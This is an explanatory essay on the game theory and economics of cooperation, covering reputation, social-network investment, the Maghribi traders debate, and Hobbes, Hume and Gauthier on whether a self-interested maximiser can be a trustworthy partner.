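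News also spreads faster when an agent's partners know one another, a condition the sociologist James Coleman called closure. An agent that cheats one of three partners can carry on with the other two if the partners are unconnected, but may lose all three if they talk to each other. Acemoglu and Wolitzky, in *Sustaining Cooperation*, cite Coleman among others for the point that exclusion is a powerful threat in small groups, where members can accurately observe each other. In a model by Nageeb Ali and David Miller that Wolitzky discusses, closed groups in which everyone is linked to everyone else support the most valuable cooperation when each agent can have only a limited number of partners.

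A threat to exclude someone also has to be believable. Matthew Jackson, Tomas Rodriguez-Barraquer and Xu Tan studied this in a 2012 model of favours between friends. Suppose doing a favour lowers a person's utility by 3, and each friendship is worth 2 in future favours. People won't do a favour to keep one friend, but they will to keep two. Ana, Ben and Chloe are all friends with each other. If Ana refuses Ben a favour, their friendship ends, and Ana has only Chloe left to lose. Chloe can see that this isn't enough to make Ana do her a favour either, so she stops helping Ana to protect herself, even if she isn't angry on Ben's behalf. By refusing Ben, Ana avoids a loss of 3 but loses two friendships worth 4 in total.

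In a ring of four friends with no links across the middle, Ana would also lose both her friends if she refused a favour. But the damage would spread round the ring to the two people who had no part in the refusal. Jackson and his co-authors looked for networks in which a refusal can harm only the two people involved and the friends they have in common. They found that these networks consist of small, closely knit groups joined together, in which any two friends have a third friend in common. According to Wolitzky, most of the linked pairs in their survey of Indian villages had a friend in common.

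### Leaving for a better partner

People often respond to an agent that cheats by finding someone else to deal with. The agent then loses the difference between what it would have got from its old partner and what it can expect from the next one. If it can immediately find another partner who is just as helpful, it loses nothing. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent that cheats and moves on every round gets 3 each time, while a loyal one gets 2.

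New partners can create a penalty for cheating by withholding help at first. Suppose they start helping each other in the second round. An agent that cheats gains 1 now but loses a round of mutual help, worth 2, when it starts again with someone else. Staying loyal is better if 2δ is at least 1, which means δ must be at least one half. A longer waiting period lowers the required δ towards one third, but honest newcomers have to wait too. Wolitzky notes that costly gifts at the start of a relationship, such as wedding rings, can serve the same purpose.

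Cooperation also depends on the alternatives to a current partner. A moderate number of cheats among the people looking for partners can support cooperation, because an agent that leaves a good partner risks ending up with a bad one. Better opportunities elsewhere can make existing partnerships harder to sustain.

Partner choice also avoids a problem with image scoring. From a record of refusals alone, observers cannot tell whether someone exploited an honest partner or punished a cheat. If people instead punish cheats by leaving, observers do not need to know why they left, because an agent that expects its partner to help has no reason to leave. Wolitzky describes a proof that, when agents can leave, records of each agent's own acts are enough to support cooperation.

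### What a good name was worth on eBay

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, measured the value of a good reputation with the help of an established dealer in old postcards, who had positive ratings from more than 2,000 buyers and only one negative rating. The dealer made up pairs of similar lots and randomly assigned one of each pair to be sold under the established name and the other under one of seven new names. The goods, service and listing information were the same.

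Across 198 pairs, buyers were willing to pay an estimated 8.1 per cent more to the established seller than to the new names. The established seller also sold 63 per cent of the lots, compared with 56 per cent for the new names. The premium was significant in a one-sided test (p = 0.044), but its 95 per cent confidence interval just includes zero, so the evidence for it is not strong. Some of the premium may also have come from buyers' own experience with the dealer rather than from public ratings. Buyers who had rated the dealer before the experiment made up 24 per cent of the bidders on the established seller's lots, counted lot by lot, and 11 per cent on the others.

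At the median price of $14.99, the premium is about $1.20 per lot. If cheating a buyer gained the dealer $15 but cost the dealer the premium on every later sale, the loss would cancel the gain after about 13 sales. A dealer who lists dozens of lots a week would reach that point quickly, so even a small premium can make honesty worthwhile for a busy seller, though it gives much less reason to someone clearing out an attic.

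That calculation assumes that cheating costs the seller the premium. In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues gave some of the new names one or two negative ratings and compared 35 more pairs of lots. Sellers with negative ratings sold 40 per cent of their lots and those without sold 46 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The ratings had no measurable effect on what buyers would pay. The sample was small, and the planted complaints were vague. The researchers' main guess is that most buyers looked only at the overall score and never opened the page that listed the complaints. They cite another study, in which the share of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it beside the score in 2003. For a maximiser, q is therefore the chance that a future partner knows about the act and takes it into account, which can be far lower than the chance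 that someone records it.

### The dispute over the Maghribi traders

Economists often cite the Maghribi traders, a group of eleventh-century Jewish merchants, as a historical example of indirect reciprocity. The traders sent goods around the Muslim Mediterranean to agents who could easily have kept the proceeds or lied about the price. Avner Greif argued that the agents stayed honest because the traders formed a coalition, in which an agent who cheated one member would lose the business of the others, including those he had never dealt with.

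Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *Contract enforcement, institutions, and social capital*, rejected this account. They found that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition existed. They argued that some of the traders had a network of trusted associates that was neither exclusive nor clearly defined, and that the traders also used the courts to enforce agreements, much as European merchants did.

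In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) replied that he had never denied that the traders used courts, and that the question was how far courts could keep a distant agent honest. He counted only four disputes about agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim ones, in the sources his critics cited. His main collection of the traders' papers has 818 documents, 26 of them from courts. But these papers survived in a synagogue storeroom, and nobody deposited them systematically. Edwards and Ogilvie argue that the collection therefore cannot show how much the traders relied on the law.

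The two sides also disagree about the case of Abūn ben Sadaqa, a trader in Jerusalem accused of embezzling another Maghribi's money. Greif had written that merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with Abūn. Edwards and Ogilvie objected that the accusation was made in a court of law and that the reprimands came from much nearer than Sicily. Greif answered that the word translated as "court" can mean any place where people gather. He also quoted the historian Jessica Goldberg, who found that Abūn cleared his name but had little success rebuilding his network.

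Both sides accept that reputation helped keep the agents honest. They disagree about whether the whole group acted together and how much courts added. Under either account, a maximiser would have had reason to be honest, as long as enough of its future business depended on people who would hear of a fraud. Abūn's case also suggests that an accusation alone can harm an agent, so an honest agent also has to work at looking honest.

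### Where reputation gives no reason to help

When nobody can observe an act, q is zero and reputation gives a maximiser no reason to help. A high average q does not change this if the maximiser can tell when others are watching. If others see half of its acts and it knows which half, it will help in those cases and refuse in the rest.

Even a public refusal to help may do an agent little harm if it can change its name. An eBay seller with a bad record could register again and start from zero, so the worst penalty was being treated as a newcomer. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick showed in 2001 that this limits how much cooperation a community can achieve when mistakes sometimes happen. The community has to treat newcomers badly enough to make a fresh start unattractive, which also harms honest newcomers.

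Reputation also depends on people reporting truthfully, which they may have no reason to do. Writing a review takes time and mostly benefits strangers, although Resnick and Zeckhauser found that about half of eBay's buyers left one. Fear of revenge can also distort reports. When buyers and sellers could rate each other, sellers often rated buyers shortly after being rated themselves, especially when both ratings were negative. Wolitzky thinks this is probably why eBay stopped sellers from giving buyers negative ratings in 2008.

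Finally, some people's complaints are ignored. Suppose an agent deals with 90 people whose complaints others would act on and ten whose complaints everyone ignores. It can cheat the ten and still have an excellent reputation. In western Kenya, Edward Miguel and Mary Kay Gugerty found that school committees in ethnically mixed areas put less pressure on parents who had not paid their fees, and that their schools had less money. They attributed this to social sanctions being difficult to impose across ethnic lines. Experiments in Kampala, which Wolitzky also describes, are consistent with this explanation. People were equally generous to members of their own ethnic group and to others when recipients could not see who was giving them money, but gave substantially more to their own group when recipients could see.

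## When is building a network a good investment?

An agent can gain from favours and a good reputation only if it has people to deal with, so it also has to decide how much time to spend getting to know them.

### What one more tie is worth

In Glaeser and colleagues' 2002 investment model, a person has a stock of social capital that brings a return each year. Part of the stock disappears every year as people lose touch, and more disappears if the person moves away. The person can add to the stock by spending time on others, but each extra unit in the same year takes more time than the last.

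Suppose one extra unit returns R in its first year. If the person stays put, a share k of it survives to the next year. With probability m the person moves, and then only a share s of the remainder survives. The person also gives next year's returns the weight δ. Each year's return is therefore worth x times the previous year's, where

x = δ × k × (1 − m + ms).

The whole unit is worth R(1 + x + x² + …), with one term for each year the person has left. Investing makes sense until the next unit would cost more than that.

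The table gives some values for people who lose touch with a tenth of their contacts each year and would keep half of the remaining contacts if they moved.

| Person | δ | Yearly chance of moving | Years left | Value of one unit, in first-year returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient and settled | 0.95 | 5% | Many | 6.0 |
| Likely to move | 0.95 | 30% | Many | 3.7 |
| Impatient | 0.7 | 5% | Many | 2.6 |
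| Near the end | 0.95 | 5% | 3 | 2.5 |

If making a tie requires an investment of three times its first-year return, only the first two people should make it. The model therefore predicts that patient people will invest more, and that people who expect to move or have few years left will invest less. New investment falls steadily with age, but young adults start with little social capital. Their stock grows until new ties no longer replace the ones that fade, so it should peak in midlife and then decline.

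The return R also depends on other people, since a club is worth little without other members. A town can therefore settle into a pattern where many people invest and each has good reason to, or one where nobody does and a newcomer who invests gets little back. As with the folk theorem, patience alone doesn't determine which pattern a group of maximisers will reach.

### Who joins clubs

To test these predictions, Glaeser and colleagues used the General Social Survey, in which about 19,000 Americans reported between 1972 and 1998 what kinds of organisation they belonged to. They belonged to 1.78 kinds on average. The number of kinds is a rough measure of social capital, because someone in three sports clubs counts the same as someone in one, and it leaves out friendships. But it correlates with other signs of involvement, such as having worked with neighbours on a local problem.

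Membership in organisations rises and then falls with age, as the model predicts. Allowing for income, birth year and other differences, people in their forties belonged to 0.20 more kinds of organisation than people under 30 and 0.51 more than people over 60. The decline also appeared among people in good health. Homeowners, who move less often than tenants, belonged to 0.32 more kinds than tenants. People in jobs with the most contact with others belonged to an average of 2.0 kinds, compared with about 1.5 for people in jobs with moderate contact.

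The evidence on patience is indirect. Each extra year of education was associated with about 0.22 more memberships, which makes sense if patient people invest in both schooling and friends. But schools may also teach social skills, or sociable people may stay in school longer.

People whose age and family situation made a move more likely also belonged to fewer organisations, but age and family can affect membership in other ways. In a later test that went against the model, Glaeser and Redlick's *Social Capital and Urban Growth* found that the prospect of leaving a declining area did not seem to affect people's investment in social capital.

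Two other predictions failed in the original data. The first was that people with high incomes would join less because their time is worth more, but they joined more. The second was that people would join more when others around them did. They joined slightly more, but the link disappeared when the researchers used a method designed to separate peer influence from other things that peers have in common.

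In these data, people's ties seem to respond to some of the same conditions as other investments, but this does not show that anyone works out the return before joining a club. Parents who join a school committee because of their children and leave when the children grow up would produce much the same age curve without thinking about returns.

### When the person in the middle loses

An investor's gain from a tie can differ from everyone else's. Glaeser and colleagues give the example of a used-car salesman whose social skills help him sell bad cars, which makes his private return larger than the return to society. The return to society can also be larger, when other people benefit from a tie they did nothing to make or keep.

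Jackson and Wolinsky (1996), in *A Strategic Model of Social and Economic Networks*, analysed this problem with what they call the connections model. Each agent benefits from everyone it can reach, directly or through others, but pays only for its own links. A decay factor, d, determines how much value survives each step. With d = 0.5, a direct contact is worth 0.5, a friend of a friend 0.25, and someone three steps away 0.125. The decay factor measures distance within the network and has nothing to do with time, unlike the discount factor δ. If each link costs the agents at both ends c, an agent's payoff is

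(the sum of d<sup>t</sup> over everyone it can reach) − c × (its number of links),

where t is the number of steps to each person.

In a star network of five agents with c = 0.6, one agent, the centre, has a link to each of the other four, who have no links among themselves. The centre gains 4 × 0.5 from its direct contacts and loses 4 × 0.6 on its links, for a net of −0.4. Each outer agent gains 0.5 from the centre and 3 × 0.25 from the other outer agents, and loses 0.6 on its single link, for a net of 0.65. The five together gain 2.2.

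Two agents must agree to form a link, but either can end it alone. The centre gains 0.1 by ending any of its links, because the link costs 0.6 and returns 0.5. The next table shows what happens as it ends them one by one.

| Links left | Centre | Each outer agent still in the star | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.4 | 0.65 | 2.2 |
| 3 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | −0.2 | 0.15 | 0.1 |
| 1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
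| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |

If the centre ends the first link, it gains 0.1 and the others lose 1.4 in total. Jackson and Wolinsky prove that, with d = 0.5, a star is the best possible arrangement for a group of five whenever c is between 0.25 and 0.875. But if c is above 0.5, a link costs more than it directly returns, so no star can last and self-interest leads to too small a network.

A longer horizon would not make the star worthwhile for the centre, because if these payoffs recur every year, it loses 0.4 every year. The calculation is narrow because it leaves out what the links are worth to the other four. A centre that gave their payoffs a fifth of the weight of its own would value the star at 0.52 − 0.4 = 0.12 and keep it.

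Self-interest can also lead to too many links. With c = 0.55, five agents can form a ring in which each has two neighbours and gets 0.4. Nobody gains by ending a link, because that neighbour would move from one step away to four, and the person beyond them from two steps to three. The group gets a total of 2.0 from the ring's five links, but would get 2.6 from a star with four.

A second model by Jackson and Wolinsky shows more clearly how too much networking can leave everyone worse off. Researchers divide their time equally among joint papers, and a paper's value to each author depends on how much time both give it. Four researchers working in two exclusive pairs get a payoff of 3 each. If one researcher from each pair starts a paper together, those two get 3.25 each, but the partners they now neglect drop to 2. The partners then have reason to look for new co-authors too. In the end everyone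 works with everyone else, and each gets only 2.33.

### When the person in the middle profits

The sociologist Ronald Burt argued that the best position in a network can be between groups that have little contact, because someone who bridges them hears what each side knows. He called the gap between such groups a structural hole. A circle of mutual friends can punish a cheat more easily, but its members tend to hear the same news. The paper *Structural holes in social networks* cites Burt's work on how managers' networks affect their promotions and salaries.

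The centre of the star is in this position, since the other four agents can reach each other only through it. It loses because it gets nothing for connecting them. If each outer agent paid it 0.2, the centre would have 0.4 and each outer agent 0.45. The centre would no longer want to end any link, and the outer agents would have no reason to bypass it, because a direct link between two of them would cost each 0.6 and add only 0.25.

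The compensation could be a commission, credit for an idea, first refusal on a deal or, in a lasting relationship, a favour in return. A star network that fails in a one-off calculation may therefore survive among agents that expect to keep dealing with each other, if they find such an arrangement.

But the centre can charge only a limited fee, because the others can link directly instead. *Structural holes in social networks* asks whether large rewards for a special position can last when everyone else also chooses links strategically. Jackson and Wolinsky give an example with three agents in a line. If the agents bargain as equals, each outer agent pays the middle one a third of d², or about 0.08 when d is 0.5. With a link cost c of 0.3, the middle agent then gets 0.57 and each outer one 0.37. If the outer agents add a direct link, all three get 0.40. The outer agents therefore add it and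 the middle agent loses its advantage, although the group's total falls from 1.3 to 1.2. If c were above a third, the outer agents would not gain from a direct link, and the middle agent could keep its fee.

Whether bridging is a good investment therefore depends on whether the person in the middle can collect a share of the value that others get from the connection, and on how easily the others can do without them. Someone who introduces two colleagues by email may collect nothing, and the two can then write to each other directly. An interpreter between two firms that share no language, by contrast, can charge for years.

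### Weak ties and jobs on LinkedIn

Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that people often find jobs through acquaintances, or weak ties, because close friends mostly know the same things they do. For decades researchers could test this only by comparing people with different networks, who also differ in ability, effort and sociability.

Wang and Uzzi (2022) describe a large causal test by Rajkumar and colleagues, which used experiments by the professional network LinkedIn. Over five years, LinkedIn randomly assigned more than 20 million users to different versions of the feature that suggests new contacts. Some versions led people to form more weak ties and others more strong ones. Because the assignment was random, the researchers could use it to estimate the effects of the ties themselves.

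The researchers counted a job as coming through a tie if someone joined a company where the contact had worked for at least a year, and the two had been in contact on the site for at least a year. A new tie to someone with ten mutual friends was nearly twice as likely to lead to a job as a tie to someone with only one. Beyond about ten, the likelihood fell, and ties with 25 or more mutual friends were less likely to lead to a job than ties with one. When the researchers measured the strength of a tie by how often the two people exchanged messages, the ties with the fewest messages led to the most jobs.

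An ordinary comparison of the same users, without the random assignment, suggested the opposite, that stronger ties were more useful. This may be because people heading for the same company tend to share many friends anyway. An agent that judged contacts by such correlations would have spent its time on the wrong ones.

The experiments have limits too. The measure does not show whether the contact passed on news or recommended the applicant, or whether the new job was better. The estimates also apply to people who act on LinkedIn's suggestions, who were somewhat younger and more eager to find work than other users. Wang and Uzzi add that the researchers had no demographic data, and cite another study in which weak ties alone were enough only for male graduates. Women competing for the same jobs seemed to need close ties to other women as well, perhaps to learn how an employer treated women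 in senior positions.

### Friendships across income groups

The largest study of friendship and income is observational. In *Social capital I*, Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022) examined 21 billion friendships among 72.2 million American Facebook users aged 25 to 44. They estimated each user's economic standing and calculated, for every county, what share of the lower half's friends came from the upper half. They then compared this share with the adult earnings of people who had grown up there in low-income families.

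Across counties, friendship between people in the lower and upper halves by socioeconomic status had a correlation of 0.65 with the later income of children from low-income families. In Minneapolis, 49 per cent of the friends of people in the lower half came from the upper half, and children from low-income families reached an average household income of about $34,300 at age 35. In Indianapolis the figures were 32 per cent and $24,700. Other kinds of social capital had little connection with later income. A standard index of participation in civic organisations, which is close to what Glaeser and his co-authors measured, had a correlation of only 0.06. Having friends who are also friends with each other was also only weakly related to later income.

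Chetty and colleagues checked some other explanations for the correlation. Friendships between rich and poor adults could result from upward mobility, since people who rise may keep their old friends. But the correlation was still 0.44 when the researchers used friendships from high school, before anyone had a career. More ambitious families might also choose well-connected places, so the researchers used estimates that compare children who moved to the same county at different ages. Counties with more friendships across income groups had larger effects on the children who grew up there. The researchers calculate that if children from low-income families grew up in counties with connections comparable to those of the average child from a high-income family, their adult incomes would be about 20 per cent higher.

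These checks support the view that children benefit from growing up in places with many friendships between people from different economic backgrounds. They don't establish that the friendships are the reason, because well-connected counties might also have better schools or something else that the researchers did not measure. A similar study in Britain has the same limitation. Meta's *New Research on the Relationship Between Friendships and Economic Opportunity* (2025) reports that children from low-income families earned 38 per cent more as adults if they grew up in areas with many such friendships.

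### Do successful people simply befriend each other?

People who have well-placed friends tend to have good jobs. Their friends may have helped them, but people also choose friends who resemble them. Two ambitious lawyers may become friends because both are doing well, even if neither has helped the other's career.

In *Social Capital and Finding a Job*, Mouw (2003) proposed a way to test whether good contacts help people find work. If they do, people with good contacts should use them more often when looking for a job, because someone whose friends can't help would do better to answer advertisements. After examining four data sets, Mouw concluded that much of the effect of contacts found in earlier studies came from similar people becoming friends.

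Later work has qualified this conclusion. Mouw (2006), in *Estimating the Causal Effect of Social Capital*, reviewed newer studies and found progress in measuring the effect. *Social capital and homophily both matter for labor market outcomes* (2016) used data from the United States, East Germany before 1989 and China after its market reforms, and found that both explanations play a part. *The Causal Status of Social Capital in Labor Markets* (2014) argues that similarity between friends is one way contacts help employers. If good workers tend to have friends who are good workers, an employer learns something about an applicant from knowing who recommended them.

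Newer evidence comes from HOPE VI, an American programme that spent $17 billion between 1993 and 2010 replacing 262 run-down public housing projects with a mix of subsidised and ordinary homes. In *Creating High-Opportunity Neighborhoods*, Chetty, Diamond and colleagues (2026) compared these projects with similar ones that were not rebuilt. Children who moved into the rebuilt public housing, and spent about five years there on average, earned 16 per cent more in their late twenties and early thirties than children in the other projects. The programme had no effect on the earnings of adults in public housing.

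Several findings suggest that other children contributed much of the gain. Children whose peers in the surrounding area had the lowest incomes showed no gain, though they also got new homes. Children's later incomes followed those of nearby children born in the same year much more closely than those of children two to four years younger. As adults, 13.4 per cent of the children from rebuilt projects lived with someone raised in the surrounding area, compared with 8.1 per cent of those from the other projects.

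The researchers could not measure the friendships of public housing children separately, so they estimated how much those friendships would have had to change to explain the whole gain from rebuilding. They cite a study comparing year groups in the same high schools, which found that a one-percentage-point increase in the share of friends from high-income families raises a child's adult income by 0.30 percentiles. At that rate, the share would have had to rise by 11.5 percentage points among public housing children. Chetty and colleagues think a change of about that size is plausible, but accept that social contact may not be the only cause.

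Selection therefore explains some of the apparent value of good contacts, but probably not all of it. If friends' success reflected only similarity, a maximiser would waste time by seeking out successful people.

### What a short calculation leaves out

The people in these studies mostly did not form ties to get a particular benefit. The children in public housing did not choose their neighbours with a career in mind, and any gain in earnings came a decade or more later. The LinkedIn users could not tell which new contacts would later work at a company with a vacancy. Wang and Uzzi describe the most useful contacts as those "least expected to be capable, or willing, to help".

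A calculation can miss returns like these if it covers only the first year. Suppose a tie takes 1 unit to make and 0.2 a year to keep up, and has a 2 per cent chance each year of bringing something worth 20. Its expected return is 0.4 a year, or 0.2 after upkeep. An agent that counts only the first year expects to lose 0.8 and does not make the tie. The patient and settled person in the first table multiplies 0.2 by 6.0, gets 1.2, which is more than the 1 needed, and makes the tie.

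Early results can also mislead the agent. If it makes 20 such ties, there is a 67 per cent chance that none brings anything in the first year. An agent that judged networking by its first-year results would usually give up, even though the expected gain over time is positive.

An agent can account for benefits it cannot describe in advance, such as a neighbour's cousin one day needing exactly what it sells. It needs only a reasonable estimate of how often ties of that kind bring something useful and how much that tends to be worth, much as an insurer can price a policy without knowing whose house will burn down. An agent that assigns such benefits a value of zero will undervalue almost all its ties, even if it plans over a longer horizon.

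### Counting dead ties

An agent can use the same argument to justify any amount of networking, because any conference or lunch might lead to something and nobody can prove that it won't. If the chance of a benefit in the example above is 1 per cent a year instead of 2, the expected return only just covers the upkeep, and the agent never recovers the 1 it spent on making the tie. A small error in estimating the chance of a rare benefit can therefore make a bad investment look good, so an agent needs evidence of how often such ties have brought benefits, including data on the ties that brought none.

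That evidence is easy to misremember, because people tell stories about the stranger on a train who offered them a job and forget the hundred who didn't. Similarly, Wang and Uzzi complain that studies of social networks focus far more on success than on failure. The LinkedIn experiments recorded about 2 billion new ties and 600,000 job changes. Even if every job change came through a new tie, that is more than 3,000 new ties per change. The true number of jobs per tie may be higher, because ties can lead to jobs long after a study ends. Clicking to connect also takes very little effort. But forming 3,000 ties would be a poor way to find a job if each one required buying a lunch.

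Using contacts can also lead to lower wages. *Social Contacts and Occupational Choice* examines American and European data from the 1990s and finds that contacts help people find jobs one to two months sooner, but at wages 5 to 7 per cent lower. Contacts may lead people into work where they know someone rather than the work they do best. If a job comes six weeks sooner but pays 6 per cent less, the lower wage cancels the gain in about two years. A calculation over a shorter period therefore overstates the value of contacts, and an agent with a longer horizon might keep looking.

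An agent can lose less on dead ties by dropping them. Suppose the 2 per cent in the example is an average, where one tie in five has a 10 per cent chance each year of bringing something worth 20 and the rest have none. If the patient agent keeps up every tie, its average net gain is 0.2 per tie made. If it can tell after a year which ties are useful and drops the rest, the average rises to about 1.0.

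In practice, an agent can rarely be sure that a tie is useless. A tie with a 10 per cent chance of bringing a benefit each year has a 59 per cent chance of bringing none in five years, so five years without a benefit doesn't show that it is useless. An agent that drops people too soon will therefore lose some of its most valuable ties. It may also benefit less from the others, if friends notice that it keeps only those who have been useful.

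## Can an agent that weighs every act be trusted as a partner?

Friends who see an agent drop ties that no longer benefit it may wonder whether it will break a promise to them for the same reason. An agent that weighs each act alone will break a promise whenever the gain exceeds the expected penalty. This may be rare, because the loss of partners and reputation usually outweighs the gain from one betrayal. But its partners know that exceptions will arise, and they can't always tell when one has.

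### The Foole and the sensible knave

Hobbes gave this way of thinking to a character he called the Foole, in the *Leviathan* chapter *Of Other Laws of Nature*. The Foole accepts that people make agreements and that others call it unjust to break them. But he argues that everyone has to look after their own survival and contentment, so it can't be against reason to break an agreement when that brings a benefit.

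Hobbes replied that we should judge an act by what the agent could foresee, so a reckless betrayal is unwise even if the agent is lucky enough to get away with it. He added that nobody can survive a war of all against all without allies, and that allies will not knowingly accept someone who thinks it reasonable to deceive them. Such a person can join or stay in a group only through other people's mistakes, which he cannot count on.

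This argument works well against a Foole who announces his views, but one who hides them can keep his allies. Some mistakes are also predictable. Suppose an agent would gain 1 by breaking an agreement and lose 50 in future dealings if anyone found out. It should keep the agreement if the chance of discovery is above 2 per cent and break it if the chance is lower. A larger loss lowers that threshold, but never to zero. Hobbes could treat the loss as death because he was thinking of people with no government to protect them. In a settled society, someone expelled from one circle can usually find another.

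David Hume's "sensible knave" exploits this gap. The knave agrees that honesty is generally the best policy, but thinks the wisest person "observes the general rule, and takes advantage of all the exceptions". *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit, 2001) quotes the line and notes that Hume answered by appealing to the peace of mind and good conscience of honest people. That answer works for anyone who would feel guilty, because guilt lowers the utility of cheating, but it gives an agent without a conscience no reason to be honest.

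*Why humans might help strangers* gives a modern argument similar to Hobbes's reply. People can never be sure that nobody is watching. If they lose much more by being seen not to help than by helping unseen, natural selection may favour those who usually behave as though they were being watched. This gives a maximiser a reason to be cautious, but the reason weakens as its judgement improves, because an agent that estimated the chance of discovery more accurately would find more of the knave's exceptions.

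### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier tried to answer the Foole without assuming he has a conscience. Gauthier asked which disposition would serve an agent best, rather than which act. A straightforward maximiser picks the best act for itself at every choice. A constrained maximiser keeps fair agreements with others who are disposed to do the same, even when breaking one would leave it better off. It does not cooperate with agents it expects will cheat.

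If agents could see each other's dispositions perfectly, constrained maximisers would cooperate among themselves and exclude straightforward maximisers. If dispositions were invisible, straightforward maximisers would do better because they could exploit constrained ones. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", somewhere between these extremes. *Prisoner Dilemma in maximization constrained* (2021) quotes his definition, under which others can judge an agent's disposition without certainty but by more than guesswork.

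Suppose an agent gets 1 if it defects on a cooperator, 2/3 if both cooperate, 1/3 if neither does and 0 if it cooperates with a defector. Apart from the scale, this is the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. The rest of the argument needs three numbers:

- r is the share of agents that are constrained maximisers.
- p is the chance that two constrained maximisers who meet recognise each other and cooperate.
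- q is the chance that a constrained maximiser who meets a straightforward one fails to recognise it and suffers exploitation. (It is no longer the chance that others hear of a refusal.)

Either kind of agent gets 1/3 if nothing comes of a meeting. A constrained maximiser gains a further 1/3 when it cooperates with another, and loses 1/3 when a straightforward maximiser exploits it. Its expected payoff is

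1/3 + rp/3 − (1 − r)q/3.

A straightforward maximiser gains 2/3 whenever it exploits a constrained one, so it expects

1/3 + 2rq/3.

The constrained maximiser therefore does better when

rp − (1 − r)q > 2rq
rp > (r + 1)q
p/q > (r + 1)/r.

| Share of constrained maximisers (r) | p/q must exceed | Highest tolerable q if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.1 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0.27 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 0.07 |
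| 0.01 | 101 | 0.008 |

When half the population is constrained, mutual recognition has to be more than three times as likely as exploitation. For other values of b and c, the ratio has to exceed 1 + c/(r(b − c)). At r = 0.5, this threshold is only 1.5 when b = 5 and c = 1, but it is 39 when b = 1 and c = 0.95. An agent therefore has to judge character very well to risk cooperating when cooperation brings little.

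The table also shows that the constrained disposition pays only when enough agents already have it. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, that means more than one in seven. In a population of straightforward maximisers, the first agent to become constrained would find nobody to cooperate with and would sometimes lose by mistakenly cooperating. Franssen (1994) argues in *Constrained maximization reconsidered* that Gauthier's case may hold only for a single agent entering a population of people who simply follow rules. If the others are also choosing their dispositions strategically, the agent has to guess what they will choose. The folk theorem leaves a similar problem open, since patient agents can settle on either cooperation or permanent refusal.

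### Why not just pretend?

An agent would do better still if it were a straightforward maximiser that seemed constrained. It would get 1 from each partner it fooled, where an honest agent gets 2/3. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent for this to work. According to Parfit, Gauthier later gave up the claim that we cannot deceive others, and suggested instead that an agent gains more by promising sincerely than it loses by keeping promises it could have broken. Parfit asks what the agent gains by being sincere if it could have got away with insincerity. He concludes that Gauthier needs the claim he gave up.

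So the argument depends on how well people can detect a cheat. *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers* found that people could not tell from a casual conversation which strangers would defect. An agent that can only guess will treat both kinds of partner alike, so p will be no higher than q. Gauthier's condition then fails whatever r is, because p must be more than twice q even when almost everyone is constrained. People who have known each other for years can presumably detect defectors better.

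The same paper discusses a theory, associated with Robert Frank and Jack Hirshleifer, that emotions such as sympathy and gratitude make people generous and also produce visible signs that are hard to fake. If so, a person who feels nothing for a partner may struggle to look trustworthy.

Costly signals can help where faces don't. *Cooperating to show that you care* explains that such a signal is reliable if sending it is worthwhile for honest senders but not for dishonest ones. Suppose a newcomer who means to stay expects 20 from a partnership, while one who means to cheat and leave expects 3. A gift that takes 5 from the giver is worthwhile only for the newcomer who means to stay. The gift therefore shows that the newcomer expects to stay for a long time, but not what they will do in the last round, when a straightforward maximiser would defect however much it had given at the start.

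A skilled deceiver has less reason to become constrained than an unskilled one. The benefit of constraint comes from partners who would otherwise detect the agent's deception, so the argument gives the agent no reason to be honest with people it can reliably fool.

### Useful dispositions and irrational acts

Gauthier argued that if an agent cannot fake trustworthiness and would do best to become trustworthy, it is rational for the agent to act on that disposition, even when keeping a particular promise makes it worse off. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* summarises this as an attempt to justify moral behaviour from instrumental rationality alone, that is, from the agent's pursuit of its own preferences.

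Parfit rejected the inference with an example about threats. Two people are on a desert island, and each can see the other's intentions. One has a bomb and carries out every threat, hoping to enslave the other. The other can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, so it is rational to acquire that disposition. Then the person with the bomb has a lapse and threatens to kill them both unless the other hands over a coconut. On Gauthier's original view, it would be rational to refuse and die.

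Gauthier later limited his claim to dispositions that the agent still has reason to think made its life go better. Parfit replied that ignoring threats might already have saved the person's life once, so the disposition would pass this test. Yet if a rescue party had just landed on the beach, dying to keep the coconut would still be absurd.

Gauthier could retreat further and say that acting on a disposition is rational only if having it benefits the agent at the time. This deals with the island example, but it undermines the case for keeping promises. Being trustworthy is useful while an agent is negotiating an agreement. But once the other party has done its part, an agent that could break its promise quickly and secretly, like the owner of the finished house, would do better to lose the disposition just long enough to do so.

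Gauthier also argued that people who accept his theory of rationality will be better off than those who accept the standard one. Parfit answered that a belief can be useful without being true. If a demon rewarded people for believing that rational acts require a pink bow tie, the belief would be useful but still false. He concluded that it can be rational to acquire a disposition even if it is irrational to act on it.

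I find it hard to see a good reply to this argument if it is about the word "rational", but a partner cares more about what the agent will do. Parfit agrees with Gauthier that a self-interested agent should become trustworthy if it can, and a partner would be safe with an agent that kept its promises even if it thought keeping them was irrational.

An agent that acts on its view of rationality and can change its own dispositions is a dangerous partner, because it will drop a useful disposition when keeping it no longer seems rational. Gauthier wrote that a constrained person is not able to take advantage of the knave's exceptions. Parfit objects that being unable to do otherwise does not make an act rational, but a partner would want the agent to have that inability.

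### Agents that can read each other

Computer programs can commit themselves in a way that people usually can't, because another program can read their instructions. *LLMs as trusted mediators* describes a program for a single round of the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the opponent's program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate.

With b = 3 and c = 1, each player gets 2. A player that submitted a program that always refuses would get 0, because the other program would detect the difference and refuse too. Submitting the matching programs is therefore an equilibrium, even though there is only one round and nobody has a reputation to protect. Both players can be straightforward maximisers, because they calculate when they choose a program, and the program then cooperates without further calculation.

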